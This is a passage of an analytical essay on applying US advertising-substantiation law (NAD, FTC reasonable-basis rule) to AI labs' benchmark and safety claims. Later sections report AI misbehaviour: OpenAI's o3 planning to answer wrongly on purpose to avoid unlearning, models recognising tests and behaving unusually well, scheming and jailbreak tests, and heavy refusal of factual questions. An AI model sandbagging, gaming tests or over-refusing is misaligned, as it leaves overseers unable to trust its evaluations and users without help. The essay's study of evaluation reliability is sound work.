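NAD can fill part of this gap by opening cases itself. Before opening one, it considers whether an advertisement exploits people's fears, raises a new issue or makes claims that consumers cannot evaluate. All of these could apply to claims about AI safety. NAD closed 33 of these monitoring cases in 2025, up from 22 in 2024, and it has hired a lawyer who focuses on AI, according to Crowell & Moring.

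Most of the AI claims that have reached NAD arrived this way. NAD opened its first AI inquiries in 2024, and one of them led a company to unlist a video that misrepresented how quickly and easily its AI tool worked. BBB National Programs doesn't name the company when describing this inquiry, but it was very probably Google. The only other company in that year's software category was AI-Pro.org, whose case seems to have been about something else.

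In 2025, NAD itself opened the cases on Apple Intelligence, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Samsung's AI refrigerators and two AI baby monitors. Apple and Microsoft have large competitors that could easily have paid the fee. None of the leading AI labs is on the 2025 list as a challenger.

Another NAD case, in 2026, concerned Kami Vision, which advertised a camera that detects falls with "99% accuracy". Mon (2026), in *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims*, counted this as the fourth AI case NAD had opened in 12 months. Kami Vision said it had stopped selling the system and making the claims, so NAD never examined the figure.

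SafelyYou, which sells a similar system to care homes, defended its claims with data on more than 143,000 falls at nearly 500 communities. NAD still found no adequate support for the claim that the system was "proven to reduce falls", because the company's own report acknowledged that its data did not establish cause and effect. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend concludes in *AI Claims Under the Microscope* that NAD will examine complex evidence closely even without a challenger to criticise it.

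That conclusion is fair for this case, but SafelyYou's report had already stated the main weakness in its evidence. A lab's safety evaluation might measure the wrong thing without anyone at the lab noticing. NAD's staff would then have to find the problem alone, and a rival's researchers would probably be better at it. In 2025, NAD handled all 33 of its monitoring cases on the Standard track, and all six Complex track cases came from outside challengers.

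Monitoring also needs funding. NAD collects a filing fee when a challenger files a case, but not when it opens one itself. A challenge body that wanted to investigate shared flaws would need income that didn't depend on the number of complaints.

Prenuvo's challenge to Ezra is the only case on the 2025 list in which a competitor clearly contested an AI claim. Ezra's website compared the two companies' scans, and Prenuvo objected to the message that Ezra's use of AI gave customers a meaningful benefit over Prenuvo. Ezra dropped that claim and two others. According to the full decision, it gave up the other eight challenged claims only in comparisons with Prenuvo and intended to keep making them elsewhere. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Ezra AI Voluntarily Discontinues Claims* (2025) is therefore only partly right in announcing that Ezra had discontinued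 all the challenged claims.

This outcome fits the incentive argument well. Prenuvo protected itself from an unfavourable comparison, but Ezra could keep telling customers that its scans were "backed by science", and NAD never considered whether the AI helped patients.

A July 2026 case is close to a second example. Project Applecart challenged a competitor, Pinpoint Targeting, over claims that its technology "found" particular people on LinkedIn, and NAD recommended changes, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Rational 360 Modify or Discontinue Claims* (2026). The dispute was about what a piece of software does, as many disputes between AI labs would be, though it does not seem to have depended on AI. NAD handled the case on its SWIFT track, so a rival can get a quick decision on a software claim if the question is narrow enough.

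### What AI labs dispute in public

AI labs already contest each other's claims, mostly through posts on X by their executives and researchers. Several prominent disputes from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what labs would bring to a challenge body, although they are not a complete list.

Comparative capability claims are an obvious target. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a chart in which its Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on a mathematics test. OpenAI employees objected that the chart included a score for Grok based on its most common answer in 64 attempts but left out o3-mini-high's score by the same method. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts too. The exchange was a small example of retaliation and ended without a decision on either company's charts. In November 2026, OpenAI made the same type of complaint about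 the nine tasks missing from Fable's leaderboard results.

Labs also dispute absolute capability claims. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had achieved a gold-medal score on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Former medallists had graded the model's answers. Thang Luong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that nobody could claim a medal without using the organisers' official marking guidelines. Google DeepMind could raise this point safely because the organisers had graded its own result, which it had yet to announce.

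Some disputes have involved commitments. In the same month, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, speaking as individual researchers, criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card. The company had signed the same commitments in Seoul as Google, so a challenge body could have asked whether xAI was keeping them.

In February 2026, Anthropic ran television commercials that showed chatbots interrupting personal advice with sales pitches. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had promised that advertising would not influence ChatGPT's answers. This was an ordinary advertising dispute, and NAD's rules would have covered it.

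A competitor also attacked a claim about risk. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had used Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, responded to the resulting alarm by suggesting that dubious studies were being used to regulate openly released models out of existence. Meta had released such models for years, so it stood to lose from such regulation. Rivals may therefore have more reason to challenge a lab for exaggerating a danger than for playing one down.

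None of these disputes concerned the result of a lab's internal safety test, which rivals usually cannot check. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but they did so by agreement.

The quickest correction came when outsiders could check the claim. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, explained that the model had found solutions that were already published. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post within days, far sooner than NAD could have decided a case. Public criticism may work better than a formal challenge for claims that anyone can check. A challenge body would therefore be most useful for claims whose evidence the lab keeps private.

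## What evidence does a claim need?

In the United States, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A claim is objective if evidence could show it to be true or false. The FTC adopted the reasonable-basis rule in 1972, and NAD uses it to judge the evidence that advertisers submit.

The rule comes from a dispute over Pfizer's advertisements for Un-Burn, an anesthetic for sunburned skin. The FTC argued that the advertisements misleadingly implied that scientific tests supported the claims. According to Quimbee, a study site for law students, Pfizer responded that its medical staff had said the claims fit the way such anesthetics work. Pfizer also said that its marketing director had read the medical literature and looked at what competitors said about similar products, but none of this was a test of Un-Burn itself.

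*The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 law review note, explains that the FTC used the Pfizer case to announce that a company breaks the law by making a claim without a reasonable basis, even if the claim is true. Cas Hobbs, who helped draft the opinion as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, recalls that it shifted the burden of proof in false advertising cases.

The FTC (1984) reasoned in a policy statement that when a company states a fact about its product, buyers assume it has good grounds, and would rely on the claim less if they knew it had none. A company that makes a claim without good grounds therefore misleads buyers even if the claim turns out to be true.

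Evidence that a company gathers after making a claim can help it, but only a little. The FTC may consider such evidence when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, whether the original evidence was good enough, or how broad an order should be. Under the same rule, an AI lab could not publish a safety result and wait for a complaint before running the test.

### How much evidence is enough

The FTC considers six factors, which lawyers call the Pfizer factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of developing the evidence, and the amount of evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. NAD uses almost the same list. Hobbs describes the approach as a sliding scale based on costs and benefits.

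A claim needs stronger evidence when the consequences of its being wrong are serious. If a camera fails to detect falls as advertised, an injured person could lie on the floor for hours, so its maker needs better evidence than a company that says its paint dries in an hour. Health and safety claims generally need more support than others, according to *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye.

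Less evidence can be enough when a true claim would help buyers a great deal but a perfect test would be ruinously expensive. Requiring that test would mostly keep useful information from buyers. Expert opinion limits this argument, so a company can't simply decide for itself that a cheap test is enough.

The factors have no set weights, and they can conflict. For example, a claim that an AI model is safe to run unsupervised could do great harm if false, but could also be very expensive to test properly.

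For health and safety claims, the FTC often requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence". This means tests or studies that qualified people have carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods experts in the field accept. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Stay ADvised* (2026) describes a 2026 dispute in which NAD applied this standard to a machine that makes disinfectant for hospitals. AceJan claimed its product killed *C. diff.*, a dangerous and hardy bacterium, in five minutes, and had a laboratory study to support this.

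NAD compared the study with the Environmental Protection Agency's test protocols, although these do not bind NAD. The study left out details of how the laboratory had prepared the bacterial spores and how pure they were, so NAD could not tell whether the test had been hard enough and found the claim unsupported. A company can therefore lose a challenge even with a real experiment and a good result if it can't show exactly how it ran the experiment.

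Establishment claims, which are claims that tests or studies prove something, face a stricter rule. The company must have the tests or studies it claims to have, and it cannot use the Pfizer factors to argue that weaker evidence would have been reasonable. For example, a review of the medical literature might be enough to support "soothes sunburn", but "a clinical study showed that it soothes sunburn" requires a clinical study.

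If an advertisement implies that tests exist without mentioning them, the FTC expects the advertiser to have the type and amount of evidence that buyers would infer. A lab's benchmark score would almost certainly be an establishment claim, because it reports the result of a test.

### What buyers take a claim to mean

NAD decides what a claim means before it looks at the evidence. It considers the overall impression the advertisement makes, including its images and layout. The advertiser has to support every message a reasonable buyer would take from the advertisement, even if the advertiser did not intend that message and other buyers would read the advertisement differently. Either side can submit a consumer survey. Without a reliable survey, NAD relies on its own judgment.

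The National Advertising Division (NAD) addressed these questions in *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), its decision on Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. Microsoft advertised Copilot as "working seamlessly across all your data". NAD thought buyers would expect to move between programs with little manual work. But Copilot's chatbot, Business Chat, could only produce text, so a user who had it draft a presentation had to copy the words into PowerPoint. NAD recommended that Microsoft disclose any important limits of this kind.

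Microsoft argued that its customers were mainly technology and business managers, who could ask questions during a sales process that typically lasted about nine months. NAD answered that a sales process cannot correct a misleading claim that attracted the customer. AI labs that sell to large companies could expect the same answer.

NAD also treated Microsoft's online support pages as advertising because they were part of a website that sold Copilot. That makes NAD somewhat more likely to review a system card, at least if the lab publishes the card on the site where it sells the model.

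### Limits that buyers have to see

A company can qualify a claim with a disclosure, but the disclosure has to be close to the claim and easy to notice, and it can't contradict the claim's main message. Apple's met none of these three requirements, according to the National Advertising Division's *Apple Intelligence* (2025).

Apple launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024. Its website listed Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, as "Available Now". Apple released the first features on October 28. Image generation and a connection to ChatGPT followed on December 11, and a feature that puts urgent notifications first followed on March 31, 2025. Apple still had not released the promised improvements to Siri, its voice assistant, when NAD closed the case on April 10.

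A footnote on the page led to small print at the bottom saying that some features would come in later software updates. NAD found that this did not correct the headline. By the time of NAD's decision, iPhone owners could use everything except the new Siri features. NAD still ruled against Apple on the features that had arrived late, because the claims were unsupported when Apple first made them.

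Apple solved the Siri problem by adding a bold sentence under each claim saying that the feature was still in development, and NAD accepted this. The late features also led to consumer lawsuits, and the plaintiffs asked a judge in May 2026 to approve a $250 million settlement, according to Mon's *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True*.

Mon also confirms that the misleading AI video from NAD's first inquiries was Google's. The video appeared to show the Gemini model responding to speech and live video, but Google had used still images and typed prompts. In a brief on-screen note, Google disclosed only that it had shortened sequences.

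Advertisers don't have to disclose every limit. Copilot could summarise documents of up to 80,000 words and rewrite passages of up to 3,000 words, limits that Microsoft mentioned only on separate support pages. Its records showed few customer complaints about them, and a typical week's logs showed few failed or shortened responses. NAD concluded that the limits did not affect how people used the product. The logs may be weaker evidence than they seem, since people who know about a limit will stop running into it.

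The maker of a smart refrigerator, presumably Samsung, told buyers they would "always know" what was inside, but the refrigerator's AI recognised only 37 foods, and only if they were unpackaged or in clear containers in the main compartment. The company agreed to drop the claim.

### Evidence that answers a different question

Most of the AI claims that NAD has rejected failed because the advertiser had evidence for a different claim from the one it made. Apple, for example, submitted demonstrations that its features worked, but the question was whether buyers could use them yet.

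NAD describes good evidence as a "good fit" for the claim. It looks for tests of the advertised product under the conditions in which people will use it, and prefers the industry's standard test if there is one. It has accepted companies' own tests of new technologies that have no standard test. The evidence can be imperfect, but a precise claim needs equally precise data.

Microsoft's productivity figures are the clearest example of evidence that didn't match the claim. The company claimed that 67% of users said they were more productive after six weeks with Copilot, rising to 70% after ten weeks and 75% after more than ten. The figures came from a survey in which 885 users at companies rated their agreement with statements about Copilot's benefits on a five-point scale. NAD found that the survey measured whether people felt more productive, but buyers would take the claim to mean that they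 were more productive. It added that people who know a tool is supposed to make them productive may be inclined to say it does.

Microsoft had a reasonable reply, since the claim covered only what users "say". NAD thought the exact percentages and periods still made it sound like a measurement, and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

The survey seems to have had another weakness, which NAD did not discuss. It apparently compared different people who had used Copilot for different lengths of time. If those who found Copilot useless stopped using it early, the group with more than ten weeks' experience would look more satisfied even if nobody's opinion had changed.

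NAD never examined Microsoft's boldest numbers because the company withdrew them during the inquiry. It withdrew five claims in all, including that Copilot users completed everyday tasks 29% faster and that customers could expect a return on investment of 112% to 457% over three years.

Two cases about baby monitoring show that a high accuracy figure isn't enough by itself. Horizon Brands' own tests found its AI monitor detected laughter with about 89% accuracy and crying with about 78%, according to BBB National Programs (2025). NAD considered the testing too limited. The monitor also worked only if the baby was in the frame and the camera was a certain distance away. Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims* (2026) says NAD also seemed concerned that it had not seen the method behind the company's motion-detection tests.

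Horizon Brands also said that the monitor would "ensure" a baby's safety. The company's tests could show at most that the monitor detected movement, and a parent would still have to reach the cot in time. NAD recommended that the company stop making the promise.

According to Kelley Drye's *NAD Decision Provides Guidance On Substantiating AI Claims* (2026), Dorel's cry translator passed partly because the company showed that the software was still about 92% accurate once installed in the bassinets Dorel sold. Horizon Brands left more doubt about how its product would perform in a real nursery.

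### "Over 99% accuracy" and "proven"

SafelyYou, which sells the fall detection system for care homes, had far more data than Horizon Brands, but NAD still rejected some of SafelyYou's claims. The results come from BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026).

| SafelyYou's claim | NAD's finding |
|---|---|
| Staff receive an alert "within seconds" | Supported |
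| One false alarm per sensor every two years | Supported |
| Detects falls with "over 99% accuracy" | Supported, but SafelyYou should disclose that the figure comes from a single study |
| "Proven" to reduce falls by 40% and related emergency room visits by 80% in the communities it serves | Supported |
| "Proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs while elevating care" | Modify or discontinue |
| "Industry-leading capabilities and reliability" | Discontinue, because SafelyYou had no reliable comparison with competitors |

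Kelley Drye's *NAD Reminds AI Advertisers* explains that the broad "proven" claim failed because the studies did not separate the software's effect from that of the caregivers, who used information from the system to change how they looked after residents. NAD noted that evidence for health and safety claims "often includes methodologically sound testing with sufficient controls". A controlled trial could have compared similar homes with and without the system.

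The 40% claim also says "proven", so it is harder to see why it survived. Kilpatrick Townsend attributes its survival to the words that limit it to communities using the product. But those words don't establish cause and effect, because the caregivers in those communities were also changing their work. NAD may have read the narrower claim as a description of what happened in those communities, and the broader one as a promise about what the AI would do anywhere.

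Kami Vision made a similar accuracy claim and drew a much worse inference from it. According to Mon, it advertised that its fall detection camera "ensures 99% accuracy, meaning no more false alerts", and elsewhere gave the figure as 99.5%. Even if the 99% figure was correct, it would not mean an end to false alerts. Suppose the camera classifies 1,000 harmless movements in a month and mistakes 1% of them for falls, sending ten false alerts. If it also detects one real fall, ten of its 11 alerts will be false.

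According to BBB National Programs' *In National Advertising Division Inquiry, Kami Vision Voluntarily Discontinues Claims* (2026), the National Advertising Division (NAD) treats the claims Kami Vision withdrew as if NAD had recommended dropping them. The company therefore can't simply start using them again.

### Differences too small to matter

A product can beat its rival in a test by chance, or by so little that no buyer would care. In a case about painkillers, the FTC's *Initial Decision* treated these as separate problems. Scientists generally ask first whether a difference is statistically significant at the 95% level, meaning that if the two drugs were equally good, chance would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. Doctors then ask whether the difference matters to patients. Beaver, an expert witness, said that "the difference, to be a difference, must make a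 difference". NAD also asks both questions about comparative claims.

Whether a lead could be luck depends heavily on the number of trials. Suppose one camera detects 96 of 100 falls and its competitor detects 92 of another 100. The margin of error for the gap between two success rates, *p* and *q*, each measured over *n* trials, is roughly 1.96 × √[(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / *n*]. Here it is almost seven percentage points, so the four-point lead could easily be luck. With 1,000 falls each and the same success rates, the margin shrinks to about two points and the lead is statistically significant.

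If each camera were tested on 100,000 falls, even a lead of 96.0% to 95.7% would be statistically significant. But in a care home with 50 falls a year, the better camera would catch only about one extra fall every seven years. The camera's maker could truthfully report the result and still mislead buyers by calling it "more reliable".

### Where puffery ends

Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would take it as fact, so it needs no evidence. Whether a phrase counts as puffery depends heavily on its context.

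In 2026 PetIQ advertised a flea collar for dogs as "the hardest working collar that money can buy". Elanco, which makes the competing Seresto collar, challenged the claim, and PetIQ replied that it was puffery. NAD accepted that the phrase might be puffery on its own. But PetIQ had put it beside claims about protection from season to season, and NAD thought buyers would conclude that the collar worked better than its competitors. PetIQ could show that its collar had the same active ingredients as Seresto, lasted as long and cost less. This was evidence of good value, but the claim needed evidence that the collar was more effective.

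The same words can be puffery in one place and a factual claim in another. The sunscreen brand Vacation calls its product the "World's Best-Smelling Sunscreen". NAD did not object to the phrase on packaging and shop signs, since nobody expects a company to have compared the smell of every sunscreen in the world. But on Vacation's website, the phrase appeared directly above a five-star rating and a count of customer reviews. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that NAD recommended changing the page because shoppers could think the reviews proved the claim.

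The same reasoning probably explains why SafelyYou had to prove that it was "industry-leading". Its website uses that phrase as the heading for a list that includes the 99% accuracy figure and the false alarm rate.

AI labs' launch pages often use this layout. Anthropic's statement that Claude Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar in coding and the sciences" would probably be puffery on a billboard. On the product page, it appears above a table of competitors' scores, so a rival could argue that the statement means Fable leads in both fields and that Anthropic has to prove it.

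Anthropic might also have to keep proving any claim that it leads the field. In a dispute between two makers of beet supplements, the National Advertising Division (NAD) held that a company claiming to be number one needs current sales data. The advertiser kept its claim only because it could produce newer figures than those it had cited. If NAD applied that rule to benchmark scores, a lab would have to revise its claim as soon as a competitor overtook it.

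## Could AI labs' evaluations meet that standard?

An AI lab that publishes a benchmark score has normally run the benchmark, so it has better evidence than many of the advertisers that lose at NAD. But a model's score on a benchmark can vary widely depending on how the lab sets up the test. To defend a score, a lab would have to show that its setup was a fair basis for the claim, much as AceJan had to explain how its laboratory prepared the bacterial spores.

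### How the setup changes a score

Many recent benchmarks give the model a long task, such as fixing a bug in a large program. The model then needs a harness (or scaffold), the software that gives it instructions and tools and controls which of its earlier work it sees and when it stops or tries again. The lab also chooses how much computing power the model can use and how many attempts it gets. Extra attempts alone can raise a score substantially. A model with a 40% chance of solving a problem on each try has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in four independent tries.

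*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the harness changed but the model stayed the same. In one case, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks, when they all used the same harness. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. That gain was about twice the gap between the highest and lowest of the six models' scores.

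Labs' launch pages also give conflicting scores. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that four labs published within a week of each other around the start of September 2026. On the AutomationBench test, Meta gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 nearly twice the score that Anthropic had reported.

| Model and benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (standard harness) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
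| Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified | 58.6% (SWE-agent, a public harness) | 72–75% (xAI's own harness) |
| GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% (a general-purpose harness) | 46% (SWE-agent) |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% (reported by Anthropic) | 50.3% (reported by Meta) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% (reported by Anthropic) | 46.7% (reported by Meta) |

Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. Several of their examples come from leaderboards and companies' own reports, where large gaps are more likely to attract attention, so the typical effect may be smaller. Still, a challenger would only have to show that the harness could plausibly explain the disputed lead.

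Marie also found that labs copy competitors' scores from each other's announcements. Google, for example, took Opus 5's 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, another benchmark, from Anthropic, while Meta listed 68.3% for the same model. Copying is reasonable if the lab names its source and the setups match. The comparison is unfair when a lab tunes the setup for its own new model but uses an older or lower-effort result for a competitor. Readers of a side-by-side table will probably assume that the models were given the same test under the same conditions, so the lab would have to prove they were or clearly disclose the differences.

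A challenge body could require each lab to disclose its harness, and ask for a rerun only when the dispute depends on the harness. Making every lab use the same harness would not fully solve the problem, because a harness can suit one model better than another.

### Leaked answers and broken questions

Labs train models on enormous amounts of public text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is the best-documented example of this. OpenAI created it in August 2024 by having software engineers remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark, and labs then used it repeatedly in model launches.

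In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which is about 16% of the whole benchmark. For example, some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the task never mentioned.

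OpenAI also had GPT-5 question other models about the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one of the original fixes word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of another fix after GPT-5 gave it only the task's ID. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had memorised answers too.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation five months later, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through memory, luck or lax tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported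 that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Someone outside the labs had also audited SWE-bench Pro. In the discussion of *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this person reported that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The auditor told the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply. If a rival had brought the same evidence to a challenge body, a lab that advertised its SWE-bench Pro score would have had to respond.

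Labs knew about some of these problems when they published their scores. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 marked the model's SWE-bench Pro score with an asterisk and a note that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Disclosing this is better than leaving it out, but under NAD's rules a footnote can't correct a headline claim it contradicts. If much of the score comes from memorisation, it doesn't show how well the model writes software.

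Private benchmarks reduce the risk of leaks but make scores harder to check. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for its predecessor. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI disclosed nothing about what was in the test or how it had checked the questions.

### The best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best rating will usually get a higher rating than if it had tested only one, even if the versions are equally good. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model and received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other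 models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the two ratings' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was just noise. This is true, but it does not answer the objection, because a company benefits from noise by picking the highest of several noisy ratings. LMArena's better argument was that the effect is small. It calculated that testing 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. It also denied favouring large labs and said any company could test privately.

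Neither side was neutral. LMArena was defending its own leaderboard, and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on it. The researchers disclosed this and said they began investigating after noticing that LMArena showed one of Cohere's models to voters less often than rival models. The study was therefore close to a competitor challenge, but there was no neutral body to decide whether the effect was closer to 11 points or to the much larger gains in the researchers' simulations.

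The Llama 4 dispute was simpler. In April 2025, Meta's entry on Chatbot Arena was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version customised to appeal to human voters, not the model people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

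Meta had a partial defence, because LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and the tested version's name included the word "experimental", as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges. But NAD looks for tests of the product on sale, and the tested version was different. NAD could have decided the Llama 4 case without special expertise in AI.

### When is 80% better than 78%?

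A small lead can be due to chance even if both models take a sound test in the same setup. Suppose one model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly and another answers 78%. If these are independent samples, the formula from the fall detection example gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, roughly twice the standard error of 2.6 points. A two-point lead therefore doesn't support the claim that the first model is better.

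However, both models usually answer the same 500 questions, which can make the comparison much more precise. Here the first model got 400 right and the second got 390. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help to separate them.

Suppose the first model alone solved 12 questions and the second alone solved two. If the models were equally good, each of these 14 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the time, so the first model's lead would be statistically significant. If the first model alone solved 60 questions and the second alone solved 50, the scores would still be 80% and 78%, but equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 39% of the time. A ten-question lead is significant only if the models differ on no more than 20 questions.

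A challenger should therefore ask for the question-by-question results, which the lab will have but seldom publishes. Without them, it takes a larger lead or a longer test to show that a difference is statistically significant. In Anthropic's table, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 6.3 points on FrontierCode 2.0. If the two models' results are treated as independent samples, the benchmark would need about 480 tasks for that lead to be significant.

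Models also give different answers from one run to the next, so a lab should repeat the test and report every run. These calculations allow only for chance, so they can't detect a better harness or leaked answers, either of which could produce a large, statistically significant lead that means very little.

### What zero failures can prove

Safety results raise a different statistical problem, because the best possible result is often zero failures. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 independent trials and the model never breaks a rule. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%. The lab can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence.

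As a rule of thumb, a model that passes every trial could still plausibly have a failure rate as high as three divided by the number of trials. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a day. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, the lab would need about three million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent, and in safety tests they often aren't. OpenAI (2025) tested models for scheming, which includes deceiving users and secretly sabotaging tasks, by running each of 13 scenarios 100 times. A model that behaved well in all 1,300 runs would have faced only 13 situations. If each situation counts as one trial, the model could still misbehave in about a fifth of situations like these. OpenAI found that results varied a great deal between scenarios, which is a good reason to count this way.

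OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra overstepped its permissions "in 0% of cases" may therefore be accurate, but how reassuring it is depends on how many different situations OpenAI tested. A challenge body could ask for that number and compare it with the wording of the claim. A record of the tests would be enough to support "we saw no failures in 200 scenarios", but supporting "the model stays within its permissions" would take much more evidence.

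### Tests that miss the problem

A lab also has to try hard to find out what a model can do, which researchers call elicitation. When a lab advertises a coding score, it has a commercial incentive to give the model good tools and instructions. That incentive reverses when the lab tests whether the model could help someone build a weapon, because a weak effort makes the model look safer.

The choice of harness could have a large effect. GPT-5 scored 12% with one harness and 46% with another on the same programming tasks. If the gap were similar in a test of hacking ability, a lab using the worse harness would find only about a quarter of what the model could do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that the outside tester METR treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds. To support a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, a lab needs an upper bound on the model's ability,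 which an ordinary test can't provide.

Faulty questions can also hide an ability. GPT-5.6 Sol had a reported score of 32.29% on one physics benchmark, but it scored over 87% on the questions that experts kept after an audit, according to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026). The two scores aren't directly comparable because they cover different sets of questions, but a gap near that size in a test of dangerous knowledge could make a model appear to be below a safety threshold that it actually exceeds. Faults matter less when the test is easy to rerun. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57% when researchers corrected a benchmark of office tasks and retested the model.

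Some models behave differently when they detect a test. In an artificial scenario from OpenAI's tests for scheming, testers told its model o3 that they were assessing its capabilities and led it to believe that a high score would result in "unlearning", the removal of some of its knowledge. The model reasoned that it could aim for exactly 50% and planned to answer certain questions wrongly. Models can also recognise tests without being told. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its alignment tests as tests, and generally behaved unusually well after doing so.

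Models' ability to recognise tests is a serious problem for any safety claim based on testing, because NAD wants products tested under the conditions in which people will use them. If a model detects that it is being tested, the test may not match those conditions, even if the task looks realistic. A rival's tests would have the same weakness. A lab defending a test-based safety claim should at least have to disclose how often the model seemed to recognise the test and whether it behaved worse when it didn't.

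### What a rival can check from outside

Rivals can test any model that a lab sells to the public. OpenAI tested Anthropic and Google models for memorised answers. Independent companies also test public models regularly. In October 2026, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* listed overall index scores of 68.90% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 67.04% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 63.13% for GPT-6 Astra, all from Vals AI's own tests.

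Outside checks are slow. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), labs report most leading models' scores themselves, and independent verification follows weeks or months after a release.

Rivals mostly can't test models that a lab uses only internally, versions without safeguards, or the systems a lab uses to monitor its models. They also can't repeat most tests of dangerous capabilities, because labs, with good reason, keep the questions secret. Government testing doesn't necessarily help. A June 2026 executive order set up an assessment of models' hacking abilities, but the benchmarks are classified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A rival therefore could not cite the results in a challenge.

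Labs do sometimes give outsiders more access. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and recommended changes to OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. But METR doesn't compete with either lab.

The best evidence of what rivals could do comes from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface that customers use. Both labs relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

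Claude did well at following its original instructions when a user tried to override them. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 got perfect scores on a test of whether they would reveal a secret password. Claude did less well at resisting jailbreaks. In the scheming tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of misbehaviour.

In tests of factual knowledge, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 answered far more but gave more false answers. In one test, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers. Anthropic could have advertised that its models made fewer false statements, and OpenAI could have advertised that its model got more answers right. Both claims would have been accurate, but either one on its own would have misled buyers.

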